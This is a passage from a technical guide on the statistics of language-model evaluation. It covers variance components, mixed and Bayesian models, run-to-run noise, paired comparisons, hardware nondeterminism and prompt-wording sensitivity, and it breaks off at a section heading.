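An estimated variance can be negative, even though a true variance cannot, because the estimate comes from subtracting one mean square from another. If the interaction mean square had been 0.8 instead of 9, the estimated interaction variance would be (0.8 − 1)/4, or −0.05. When there is no interaction, both mean squares estimate run noise, and the interaction mean square is smaller about half the time. A slightly negative estimate usually means that the component is near zero or too small for the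 study to detect. A large negative estimate is a reason to check whether the equation fits the design.

Analysts normally report a negative variance estimate as zero. The depression study kept negative values while solving for the other components and set them to zero only afterwards, so that the change would not distort the other estimates. An average of components over many studies should use the original values, because replacing the negative ones with zero raises the average.

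### Restricted maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood chooses the variance components that make the observed scores most probable, usually assuming that the effects follow normal distributions. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives variances that are slightly too small because it treats the estimated grand mean as exact, the same mistake as dividing by *n* instead of *n* − 1 when computing a sample variance. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) avoids this by using only differences among scores, which do not depend on the grand mean. For complete, balanced data with no negative estimates, REML and mean squares give the same results.

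Most analysts fit these models with software such as lme4, a package for the statistical language R. The formula for the invented data is

```
score ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | model:prompt)
```

The first 1 stands for the grand mean. The term `(1 | model)` gives each model its own random shift and estimates the variance of those shifts. The other two terms do the same for prompt variants and for combinations. The software estimates run noise automatically, without a term in the formula. With one run per combination, the analyst has to leave out the combination term.

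REML is most useful when scores are missing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* had no results for one model on one benchmark. Its mean-square analysis had to drop that model, leaving five, while REML could use all six models and 92 of the 96 planned combinations. The interval for the generalizability coefficient still ran from 0 to 0.89.

An analyst can also treat the language models as fixed effects. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) compared seven models with the formula `accuracy ~ model + (1 | test_item)`. This formula estimates a separate accuracy level for each model, which suited the question of whether ChatGPT-4 was more accurate than the others (it was). It does not estimate between-model variance, so it cannot give a reliability coefficient.

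Software will fit a formula even when it does not match the design, and the resulting error can be large. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies a number that a probe, a simple detector, reads from a model's internal activity. Its 36 prompt wrappers came from combining each of six wrappers for one arm of a comparison with each of six for the other. Treating them as 36 independent draws gave the full design a generalizability coefficient of 0.629, while treating them as a six-by-six crossing, which matches how they were built, gave 0.257.

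A formula may also have too few terms to answer the question. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, aims to show whether an audit needs more iterations or more models. But its reported fit has only one random effect, for each combination of model and prompt. This separates run noise from all other variation, which helps in choosing the number of iterations, but it does not separate variation between models from variation between prompts.

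REML normally keeps variance components at or above zero, so a component whose mean-squares estimate would be negative is estimated as exactly zero. In the probe study, which grouped seven models into families, the estimated family component was zero, while the family × wrapper interaction accounted for 9.3% of the variance. With so few families, the zero is weak evidence that families have the same average. Because zero is the lowest value a component can take, the usual chi-square test of whether a single component is zero gives a p-value about twice as large as it should be.

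### Right-or-wrong scores on two scales

An analyst can apply these methods to single answers, scored 0 or 1, instead of percentages. Mean squares then give components on the probability scale. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) works on the log-odds scale. It treats each answer as a weighted coin toss, adds up the effects of model, item and prompt variant in log-odds, and converts the sum into the probability of success. In lme4, the formula for a crossed evaluation becomes

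```
correct ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | item) + (1 | prompt)
            + (1 | model:item) + (1 | model:prompt)
            + (1 | item:prompt)
```

and the analyst specifies a binomial distribution. Repeated runs would allow a further term for the three-way interaction.

On the log-odds scale, the variance of run noise is fixed rather than estimated from the data. An answer counts as correct when its log-odds plus a random draw from the standard logistic distribution exceed zero, and that distribution has a variance of π²/3, about 3.29. Hardy and colleagues use this constant for the noise in their agent data, where repeated runs are rare, and include the task × model × scaffold interaction in it. The constant is a convention that sets the unit for the other components, so it doesn't measure how consistently a model answers.

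Each component's share of the variance differs between the scales. Suppose one prompt variant raises a model's log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 and another lowers them by 0.5, on each of two sets of items. The model gets items in the first set right about half the time and items in the second about 95% of the time, and the items within each set are equally difficult.

| | Accuracy near 50% | Accuracy near 95% |
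|---|---|---|
| Prompt variance, log-odds | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Run noise, log-odds | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Prompt share, log-odds | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Prompt variance, squared points | 150 | 6 |
| Run noise, squared points | 2,350 | 517 |
| Prompt share, probability | 6.0% | 1.1% |

The same shift in log-odds changes accuracy much less near 95%, so on the probability scale the prompt variance is 25 times smaller for the easy items. Run noise also shrinks, but by less, so the prompt's share of the variance falls. Two studies of the same prompts could report shares of 7% and 1% solely because they used different scales.

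A leaderboard reports percentages, so the standard error of its scores requires components on the probability scale. The log-odds scale is better for testing whether a prompt has a similar effect on easy and hard benchmarks. No single multiplier converts one set of components into the other, because how much each one shrinks depends on the others. An analyst can convert log-odds components by simulation, drawing many models, items and prompt variants from the fitted distributions, turning each combination's log-odds into a probability, and splitting the variance of those probabilities into components. Stanford AIMS Lab obtains its probability-scale components this way.

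### NIST's mixed models for 22 language models

NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), demonstrates generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) on results from 22 language models on three common benchmarks. These are GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual examination). The GLMMs give each question a random effect for its difficulty and estimate a latent capability for each language model.

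On GPQA-Diamond, NIST compared three ways to estimate generalized accuracy, the accuracy expected on similar questions. The simple average with its usual standard error had the widest 95% intervals. Running several trials of each question narrowed the intervals, and the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) narrowed them further. All three methods gave similar accuracy estimates.

The GLMM's extra precision depends on extra assumptions, including one about how question difficulty varies. Keller and colleagues claim the advantage for well-specified models and also tested it on simulated data, where the true accuracy is known. With real data, nobody can check an interval against the truth, so a narrower one could be either more efficient or overconfident. The fitted model can still be checked in some ways. For example, its difficulty estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels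 that GPQA's question writers had assigned.

The GLMMs also split the variance into a part between questions and a part within them, which can distinguish tasks with similar average scores. The models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Performance varied more between questions on the penguin task, whereas more of the variation on the fallacies task came from inconsistent answers to the same question.

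For a single model at a given accuracy, the variance between questions and the variance within them add up to a fixed total, so a larger share for one leaves less for the other. For right-or-wrong answers with 83% accuracy, that total is 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.14. An evaluator who wants a more precise score for generalized accuracy would therefore gain more from repeated runs on the fallacies task than on the penguin task, where new questions would help more than repeated runs.

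A random effect for each question doesn't cover every source of variation between questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses one to account for repeated answers when it compares models with and without search, but its formula has no term that lets the effect of search vary by question. If the effect does vary, the interval for its average will tend to be too narrow for a claim about new questions.

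### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian analysis can use the same equation but adds a prior distribution for each unknown, including the standard deviation of every random effect. The prior describes how plausible each value is before the analyst sees the scores. Combining it with the scores gives an updated description, called the posterior distribution.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for this, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The analyst writes down the model and its priors, then checks that scores simulated from them are sensible. The software then draws samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a procedure that visits values in proportion to their posterior probability. By default it runs four separate chains, each of which discards 2,000 warm-up draws and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000. Before using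 the results, the analyst checks that the four chains agree, that the sampler reported few or no numerical failures, and that the draws contain enough independent information.

The hierarchical model uses data from related groups to estimate each group's accuracy. If one part of a benchmark has few answers, the model pulls that part's estimated accuracy towards the average of similar parts, and it pulls less when there are more answers. This partial pooling makes estimates for small groups more stable, which matters for agent tasks because each can cost hundreds of dollars, limiting how many answers can be collected.

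Pooling changes estimates little when there is plenty of data. In the first HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The statistical model estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding, with a 95% interval from 44% to 49%, and at 84% on reasoning, with an interval from 83% to 85%. Ordinary 95% intervals for the same counts would be nearly identical, at about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues say the conventional standard errors were much narrower than the model's intervals and call them overconfident, but a bar of one standard error each way is only about half as wide as a 95% interval.

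Priors matter more for the variance components. This example's prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but coding and reasoning turned out to be about 1.8 apart. Thousands of answers determine each domain's accuracy regardless of that prior, but the model has to infer the standard deviation from only two domains, so that estimate depends heavily on the prior. An analyst who wants to report such a component should refit the model with a wider prior and see how much the estimate changes.

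Another HiBayES example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. Each model attempted most tasks about ten times per setting, and on most tasks the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. Luettgau and colleagues compared a binomial model with a beta-binomial one, which lets the success rate for each combination of model, task and reasoning effort vary around the rate that the other effects predict. This extra variation acts as the highest-order interaction, and it can be estimated because the runs were repeated. The beta-binomial model scored better on a measure of how well it would predict new data. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also chose a beta-binomial model after trying several structures, and included a model × temperature interaction because higher temperatures lowered one model's success rate but not the other's.

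Bayesian models suit leaderboards with many gaps. Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, so besides fitting each benchmark separately, they fitted one Bayesian model to all nine, linked by the language models and scaffolds they shared. They warn that where no shared condition links two groups of results, the prior will still produce an estimate of the difference between them, but the data will not have identified it. They calculate the reliability coefficient from every posterior draw, as does *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), and the spread of these values gives an interval for the coefficient.

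### How little a few levels reveal

The precision of a variance component depends mainly on how many levels of the facet the study included. Five prompt variants supply five draws from the distribution of prompt effects, regardless of how many items and runs each one covers. If the effects are normal and the analyst could observe them without noise, their sample variance *s*² would give the 95% interval

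$$\frac{(n_p-1)\,s^2}{\chi^2_{0.975}} \;\le\; \sigma^2_p \;\le\; \frac{(n_p-1)\,s^2}{\chi^2_{0.025}}$$

where the denominators are percentiles of the chi-square distribution with $n_p - 1$ degrees of freedom. For five variants they are 11.14 and 0.484, so the interval runs from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate.

| Prompt variants | Interval for the variance (multiple of estimate) | Interval for the standard deviation (multiple of estimate) |
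|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 40 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 | 0.80 to 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.3 | 0.88 to 1.2 |

Real estimates are less precise because prompt averages contain noise. In the invented data, the prompt component was 1. Applying the same percentiles to the prompt mean square of 33, and treating the interaction mean square of 9 as exact, gives an interval for the component from 0.12 to 11. The standard deviation of prompt effects could therefore be anywhere from about a third of a point to more than three points.

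An estimator can be right on average and still be far off in any one study. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* simulated 200 studies, each with 210 subjects and three wordings of a judge's instructions. On average, the mean-square method recovered the variance between wordings. But in a single study with three wordings, the upper limit of the interval for that variance is at least 40 times the estimate.

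Reliability coefficients are also imprecise when there are few models. The six invented models have an estimated between-model variance of 25, with an interval from about 9 to 153. For one run under one prompt variant, the generalizability coefficient is 25/28, or 0.89, but it could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.98 even if the other components were known exactly. A simple check is to repeat the analysis leaving out each model in turn, as *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) does. If the coefficient changes a lot when one model is left out, it reflects that model's distance from the others more than the precision of the test. The check can't show how models outside the study would behave.

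The model × prompt interaction is easier to estimate than the prompt's main effect. With six models and five prompt variants, the interaction has 5 × 4 = 20 degrees of freedom, while the main effect has 4. In the invented data, the interaction estimate is 2, with an interval from 1.1 to 4.4. Adding six more models would increase the interaction's degrees of freedom to 44 and narrow that interval, but the main effect would still have only 4.

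## Variation between repeated runs of the same prompt

A model that answers the same items twice under the same prompt variant rarely gets exactly the same score. With several runs, an evaluator can split the variance of one model's answers into run noise and variation between items, without data from other models.

### Splitting one model's variance

Let $P_i$ be the probability that the model answers item *i* correctly in any one run, and $\bar P$ the average of these probabilities over the items. A single answer scores $X$, either 1 or 0, and its distance from the average has two parts:

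$$X - \bar P = (X - P_i) + (P_i - \bar P)$$

Here $X - P_i$ is the luck of the run, and $P_i - \bar P$ is how easy the item is for this model compared with the rest. To get the variance, square both sides and average over runs and items. The cross-product drops out, because luck averages to zero on every item. This leaves the law of total variance:

$$\text{Var}(X) = \text{Var}(P_i) + \text{mean of } P_i(1-P_i)$$

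If $P_i$ is the probability that the model answers item $i$ correctly, the mean of $P_i(1-P_i)$ is the run noise in a single answer. For right-or-wrong items, this noise and the variance of $P_i$ across items add up to $\bar P(1-\bar P)$. The table shows three hypothetical models that all average 50% on benchmarks of 30 items.

| How the model answers | Variance between items | Run noise per answer | SD between runs | Usual standard error |
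|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item is a coin toss | 0 | 0.25 | 9.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Half are coin tosses, a quarter always right, a quarter always wrong | 0.125 | 0.125 | 6.5 points | 9.1 points |
| Half always right, half always wrong | 0.25 | 0 | 0 points | 9.1 points |

The standard deviation between runs is the square root of run noise divided by the number of items, so for coin tosses it is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. This is the maximum for 30 independent answers, because $P(1-P)$ never exceeds 0.25. The usual standard error combines both sources of variance, so it is the same in every row and doesn't measure how much a rerun would change the score.

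The standard deviation of total scores across a few repeated runs is a poor estimate of run noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends calculating the variance between runs separately for each item and then averaging over items. In his simulation of 100 coin-toss items with five runs each, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate. It typically missed the true run noise by about 70%, compared with about 3% for the item-level estimate. Coin tosses are the most favourable case for Wang's method, but it needs no extra runs if the evaluator has kept the individual answers.

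### Reasoning models on small mathematics sets

Scores vary most between runs on short benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small reasoning models with 20 random seeds each on three mathematics benchmarks: AIME'24 (30 problems), AMC'23 (40) and MATH500 (500). It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest variation on the two short benchmarks.

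The upper end of that range is too high to be a standard deviation if answers are independent, because the standard deviation then can't exceed 9.1 points on 30 problems or 7.9 on 40. The range may instead show the gap between a model's best and worst runs. The same paper gives results for a larger group of models, with ten seeds on the short sets and three on MATH500. Those standard deviations are mostly between 2 and 9 points on the short sets and below 2 points on MATH500, which is consistent with the formula.

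Even a standard deviation of 5 points can hide a real improvement or make a false one appear. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. DeepScaleR, a further-trained version of that model, averaged 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6. With one run of each model, run noise alone would give the 8-point gap a standard error of about 8 points. Averaging ten runs of each reduces it to 2.6, small enough to show that DeepScaleR did better on these problems. The Open-RS developers, who started from the same DeepSeek model, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant gain when they repeated the tests.

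They recommend at least ten seeds for sets this small. However, averaging ten runs only slightly improves the precision of an estimate of accuracy on similar problems outside the test. At 28.7% accuracy, the usual standard error for one run on 30 items is 8.3 points. Subtracting the variance between runs leaves a standard error of about 6.7 points from the choice of problems, so averaging ten runs lowers the total only to about 6.9 points.

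### Comparing two models on the same items

Shared item difficulty cancels when two models answer the same items. A paired comparison takes this into account in the standard error: the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and then measures how much those differences scatter. For models *A* and *B*,

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

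An unpaired comparison of two models ignores the covariance between their scores, which reflects their tendency to succeed on the same items. Run noise is independent between the models, so it doesn't contribute to this covariance. Pairing therefore doesn't remove it, and the variance of the score difference includes the run noise of both models.

Suppose two models each have a 90% chance of success on the same half of 100 items and a 10% chance on the other half. For each model, the variance between items is 0.16 and the variance from run noise is 0.09. An unpaired comparison has a variance of 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 per item. The covariance between the models is 0.16, so pairing reduces the variance to 0.50 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.18. The remaining variance is all run noise, which more runs can reduce. The table compares this example with Wang's figures for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems,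 for models that solve about half of them.

| Analysis | Standard error in the invented example | Detectable difference on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 7.1 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 5.8 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4.2 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1.3 points | 2–4 points |

The invented example averages over ten runs, and the detectable difference is again the gap needed for significance at the 5% level. Pairing and averaging work much better together because each removes a different source of error. The invented models have exactly the same strengths, so with pairing and enough runs, the standard error of the difference between them would approach zero. With real models, the model × item interaction remains after pairing and averaging, and only adding items reduces the error it causes.

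An evaluator who has two models' scores on each item can make a paired comparison without collecting new data. According to Wang, however, the report on Meta's Llama 3 models gave unpaired intervals of about 7 points either way on HumanEval. With intervals that wide, two models would have to differ by about 10 points to be distinguished.

Wang estimated the usual size of each component by applying paired comparison to every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all. He plotted only pairs with fairly close scores, since telling a very strong model from a very weak one doesn't require a test. For most pairs, run noise was larger than the remaining variation between items. On MATH500, where he had about 1,000 answers per model to each problem, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from runs. For two versions of a model in training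 on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from items was about a sixth of that from runs.

This finding applies to differences between models. In the invented example, items contribute more variance than runs to each model's own score, but none to the difference between the two scores. The relative size of run noise and item variation also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise was larger than item variation at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

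Because that total is stable, the standard error of the gap between two similar models is roughly the usual standard error of one model's score when each model answers each item once. An unpaired analysis would give a standard error about 40% larger. Wang's data come entirely from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and he did not adjust for grouped items, so the approximation may fail elsewhere.

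Estimates of item variation need the same correction for leftover run noise as estimates of the variance between models. Wang tested the correction on MATH500 with five answers per problem. Without it, the estimated item variation between two models was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

Averaging over runs estimates how often a single answer is right, but people may not use the model by taking a single answer. Wang gives the example of two models, one that is right 60% of the time on every item and one that is right 90% of the time. If users take the most common of many answers, both models get almost everything right.

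### Refusals that change between runs

Safety evaluators often test each harmful request once and record whether the model refused. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often that result would change if the request were repeated. Four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) answered 876 harmful requests from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

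A request flips if its five answers at one temperature don't all get the same label. Depending on the model, 4.9% to 12.0% of requests flipped at temperature 0, and 12.6% to 23.6% flipped at temperature 1. Many flips were between refusal and partial compliance. Across all 20 answers to each request, an average of 24.9% of requests got more than one label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

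Unlike a variance component, a flip rate rises with the number of runs. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time and otherwise refuses, the probability that the runs do not all give the same result is 41% for five runs and 88% for 20. Two studies with different numbers of seeds can therefore report very different flip rates for equally consistent models.

Flips also affect a model's overall refusal rate less than these percentages suggest. If 23.6% of the 876 requests were coin tosses between refusing and complying, and the rest never changed, the refusal rate would have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points between runs. A single answer is much less reliable for a claim about one request. Using a larger Llama model as the judge, Larsen found that the label of one Llama 3.1 8B answer at temperature 1 matched the most common label from five seeds 90.3% of the time.

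### Hardware and judge noise

The seed should make no difference at temperature 0, so the hardware probably caused some of the flips Larsen found at that setting. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a different order changes the total in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but not in the 32-bit format FP32. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size, which is the number of prompts they process together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) identifies batch size as the source of nondeterminism when a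 model runs on a single processor.

The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the probabilities of "know" and "have" differed by about a hundredth of a percentage point on one set-up, while on another "know" was clearly more probable. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and a change in one token can change everything after it.

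Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across these combinations. With FP32, the standard deviation was zero. On MATH500, the standard deviation with BF16 was only about 1 point, and models that don't reason at length varied less on AIME'24. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore doesn't replace averaging over runs. It can also change the model's expected score, which averaging does not.

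An evaluator who controls the hardware can hold it constant, or vary it deliberately and treat it as a facet. With a model that another company hosts, the evaluator usually can't do either, so hardware differences become part of run noise. Hardware differences may explain some of the variation that Hochlehnert and colleagues found when one model's average on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. But if single runs had a standard deviation of 6 points, even ten-run averages from the best and worst of five clusters would differ by about 4 points by chance alone.

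Judges also add noise, which an evaluator can measure by having the judge grade the same answer more than once. Larsen measured it on requests for which a model had given five identical answers. The judge labeled those identical answers inconsistently for 1 of 643 requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge alone. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 50 of the 81, though those requests may be easier or harder to label. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it less consistent.

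*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and interpret images, measures how much the overall success rate varies between complete reruns and between repeated gradings of the same transcripts. Across three complete reruns, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. When the judge graded a fixed set of transcripts three times, it was 0.95 and 0.79, respectively. Judge noise looks about as large as the variation between complete reruns, but three repetitions are too few for a precise comparison.

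### Seeds that affect many items at once

Dividing run noise by the number of items is correct only if the noise is independent across items. That assumption can fail when an evaluator uses one seed for a whole pass through the benchmark, because every item then gets the same random numbers at the same step. Random numbers that make the model more likely to choose B at a given step will do so on every item it answers at that step.

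If luck on any two items has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score between runs becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With 100 items, a correlation of 0.02 between the items' run-to-run errors would triple the variance of the mean score across runs. Measuring run noise separately for each item would miss this increase.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for correlations between items in repeated answers from small models. He found none in 12 experiments in which every answer had its own seed, though his test could have missed a small group of related items. When all the items in a pass shared a seed, the proportions of A, B, C and D among Qwen2.5-7B's answers varied between passes about 12 times as much as chance would predict. The number of correct answers did not vary more than usual, because a pass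 that favoured B gained on items where B was correct and lost on the others, and these effects cancelled. They might not cancel on a benchmark where one letter is correct more often than the rest, but giving each answer its own seed avoids the problem.

Training also involves random seeds, which set a model's starting values and often the order of its training data. Rerunning a finished model can't reveal their effect, because the effect is part of the model's average score. This matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new training method works better, but not to someone choosing between finished models. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement from ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values. The standard deviation between models was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing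 sentence endings, which is less than half the usual standard error for that benchmark. On BIG-Bench Hard it was 0.9 points, about one and a half times the usual standard error. Training several copies of a large model is usually too expensive, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation between the last few saved versions from one training run instead. The effect can extend to safety. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 150 small models, training data explained about half of the variance in how often safeguards failed, and differences between training runs explained the rest.

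## Variation from prompt wording, templates and few-shot examples

Researchers measure the effect of the prompt by testing the same model on the same items with several versions of the prompt, since repeated runs with one prompt do not show it. Estimates of the effect differ greatly, partly because researchers disagree about which prompts count as versions of the same task.

### Three kinds of prompt variant

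A paraphrase changes the words of the instruction or the question. A template change keeps the words but changes the layout, such as the separators, capitalization or the position of the instruction. A few-shot variant changes the solved examples that come before the question, or their order.

Prompt wording, templates and few-shot examples can all contribute to the prompt, item × prompt and model × prompt terms in the crossed model. How much they contribute to each term depends largely on whether every item gets the same change.

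| Variant | Example | Scope | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | "Choose the correct answer" becomes "Pick the right option" | All items | Prompt, model × prompt |
| Reworded questions | Someone paraphrases each question separately | One item each | Item × prompt, model × item × prompt |
| Template | A line break replaces the colon after "Answer" | All items | Prompt, model × prompt |
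| Few-shot examples | Five different examples, or the same five reordered | Usually all items | Prompt, model × prompt |

When each question has its own paraphrase, some rewordings may help and others may hurt, so their effects tend to cancel in the average. If the changes in the probability of a correct answer are independent across items, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the resulting change in the average over 1,000 items has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. A shared template that lowers the probability by 2 points on every item lowers the average by 2 points, regardless of the number of items. Separate paraphrases can also shift the average if they have something in common, for example if the paraphraser tends to simplify the language.

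### Early results were ranges

Two papers from 2024 drew attention to the problem. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only formatting details such as spacing, capital letters and separators. The largest spread in accuracy they found, cited by Messing, was 76 points. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues reworded the instructions instead. They also found large differences and called for evaluations that use several prompts.

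The 76 points are a range, the best score minus the worst. A range depends on only two of the variants and tends to grow as researchers try more of them. A variance uses all the scores, and its expected value does not depend on the number of variants. The table gives the expected range when prompt effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Prompt variants tried | Expected range |
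|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points |
| 100 | 15.0 points |

The most quoted score ranges come from the model and task with the largest spread. They show how much a score can depend on formatting, but an evaluator can't convert them into a standard error for another benchmark.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how small changes to a prompt affect accuracy on eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, GPQA, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are HumanEval, which tests programming, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main comparison covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, three Llama models and three Qwen3 models. A smaller check on Gemma, Mistral and Phi models gave broadly similar results.

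The researchers used 15 kinds of change, in four groups:

- Six alter words or spacing: typos, missing stopwords (common words such as "the"), merged words, split words, and two kinds of extra space.
- Three pad the start and end of the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks.
- Three add text: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Three are paraphrases by GPT-4o.

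Each change had to preserve the correct answer. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level changes and found five in which the change had damaged information needed for the answer. Not all the changes are slight, however, as the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo.

The next table shows results for four of the 15 changes, using prompts without few-shot examples. Accuracy is the average over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, and the other columns give the change in points. The paraphrase column covers versions that GPT-4o wrote without being told what to alter.

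| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks | Persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −4.0 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | −8.5 | −16.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | −9.3 | −7.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −6.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
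| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | −7.1 | −10.5 | −5.3 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | −14.8 | +3.2 |

Typos lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on average, and quotation marks by 8.7. But the losses from typos had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points across the eight models, compared with 7.2 for quotation marks. Typos therefore had mostly a main effect, while quotation marks also had a large model × prompt interaction.

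Quotation marks also changed the models' ranking more than typos did. Romanou and colleagues compared the order of the six open-weight models before and after each change, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the order stays the same and 0.94 when only two neighbouring models swap places. Without few-shot examples, the average correlation was 0.82 for typos and 0.67 for quotation marks.

Paraphrases made little difference to most models. GPT-5 was the main exception, but its losses varied between benchmarks. The most harmful of the three kinds of paraphrase lowered its score by an average of 5.7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 12.4). Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. If so, these results could understate the effect of rewording by people.

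A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between models with almost equal scores. Some swaps may come from the three-way interaction of model, item and prompt, which would average out on a longer benchmark. The result shows that rankings are fragile, but it does not show that most changes affect the gap between a clearly better model and a clearly worse one.

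### Unreadable answers and copied typos

The largest fall in the table, 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, probably reflects many wrongly formatted replies, not just a failure to understand the questions. The evaluation counted an answer only if the model put its letter inside a specified tag, and with both few-shot examples and quotation marks, this model's average accuracy was 10.7%, well below chance.

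An earlier version of the paper avoided this problem for open-weight models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the answer options. With this method, the three kinds of padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 2.4 points without examples. With written answers, they lowered it by 9.5 points. The size of a prompt effect can therefore depend on how the evaluator reads the answer.

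On HumanEval, word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied split words from the prompt into its program, which then failed to run even when the logic was right. On GSM8K, padding reduced the same model's accuracy from 65% to 20%, but Llama 3.3 70B lost only 5 points. Adding text to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy by 12 points, which suggests that its score on the original prompt understated its ability.

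Typos, missing stopwords and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.8 points when it answered directly and only slightly less, by 2.4 points, when it reasoned in writing first.

Romanou and colleagues also applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions when testing Qwen3 8B. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone, so testing one change at a time would not have predicted these losses. The result depended on which change came first.

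### What half of the variance means

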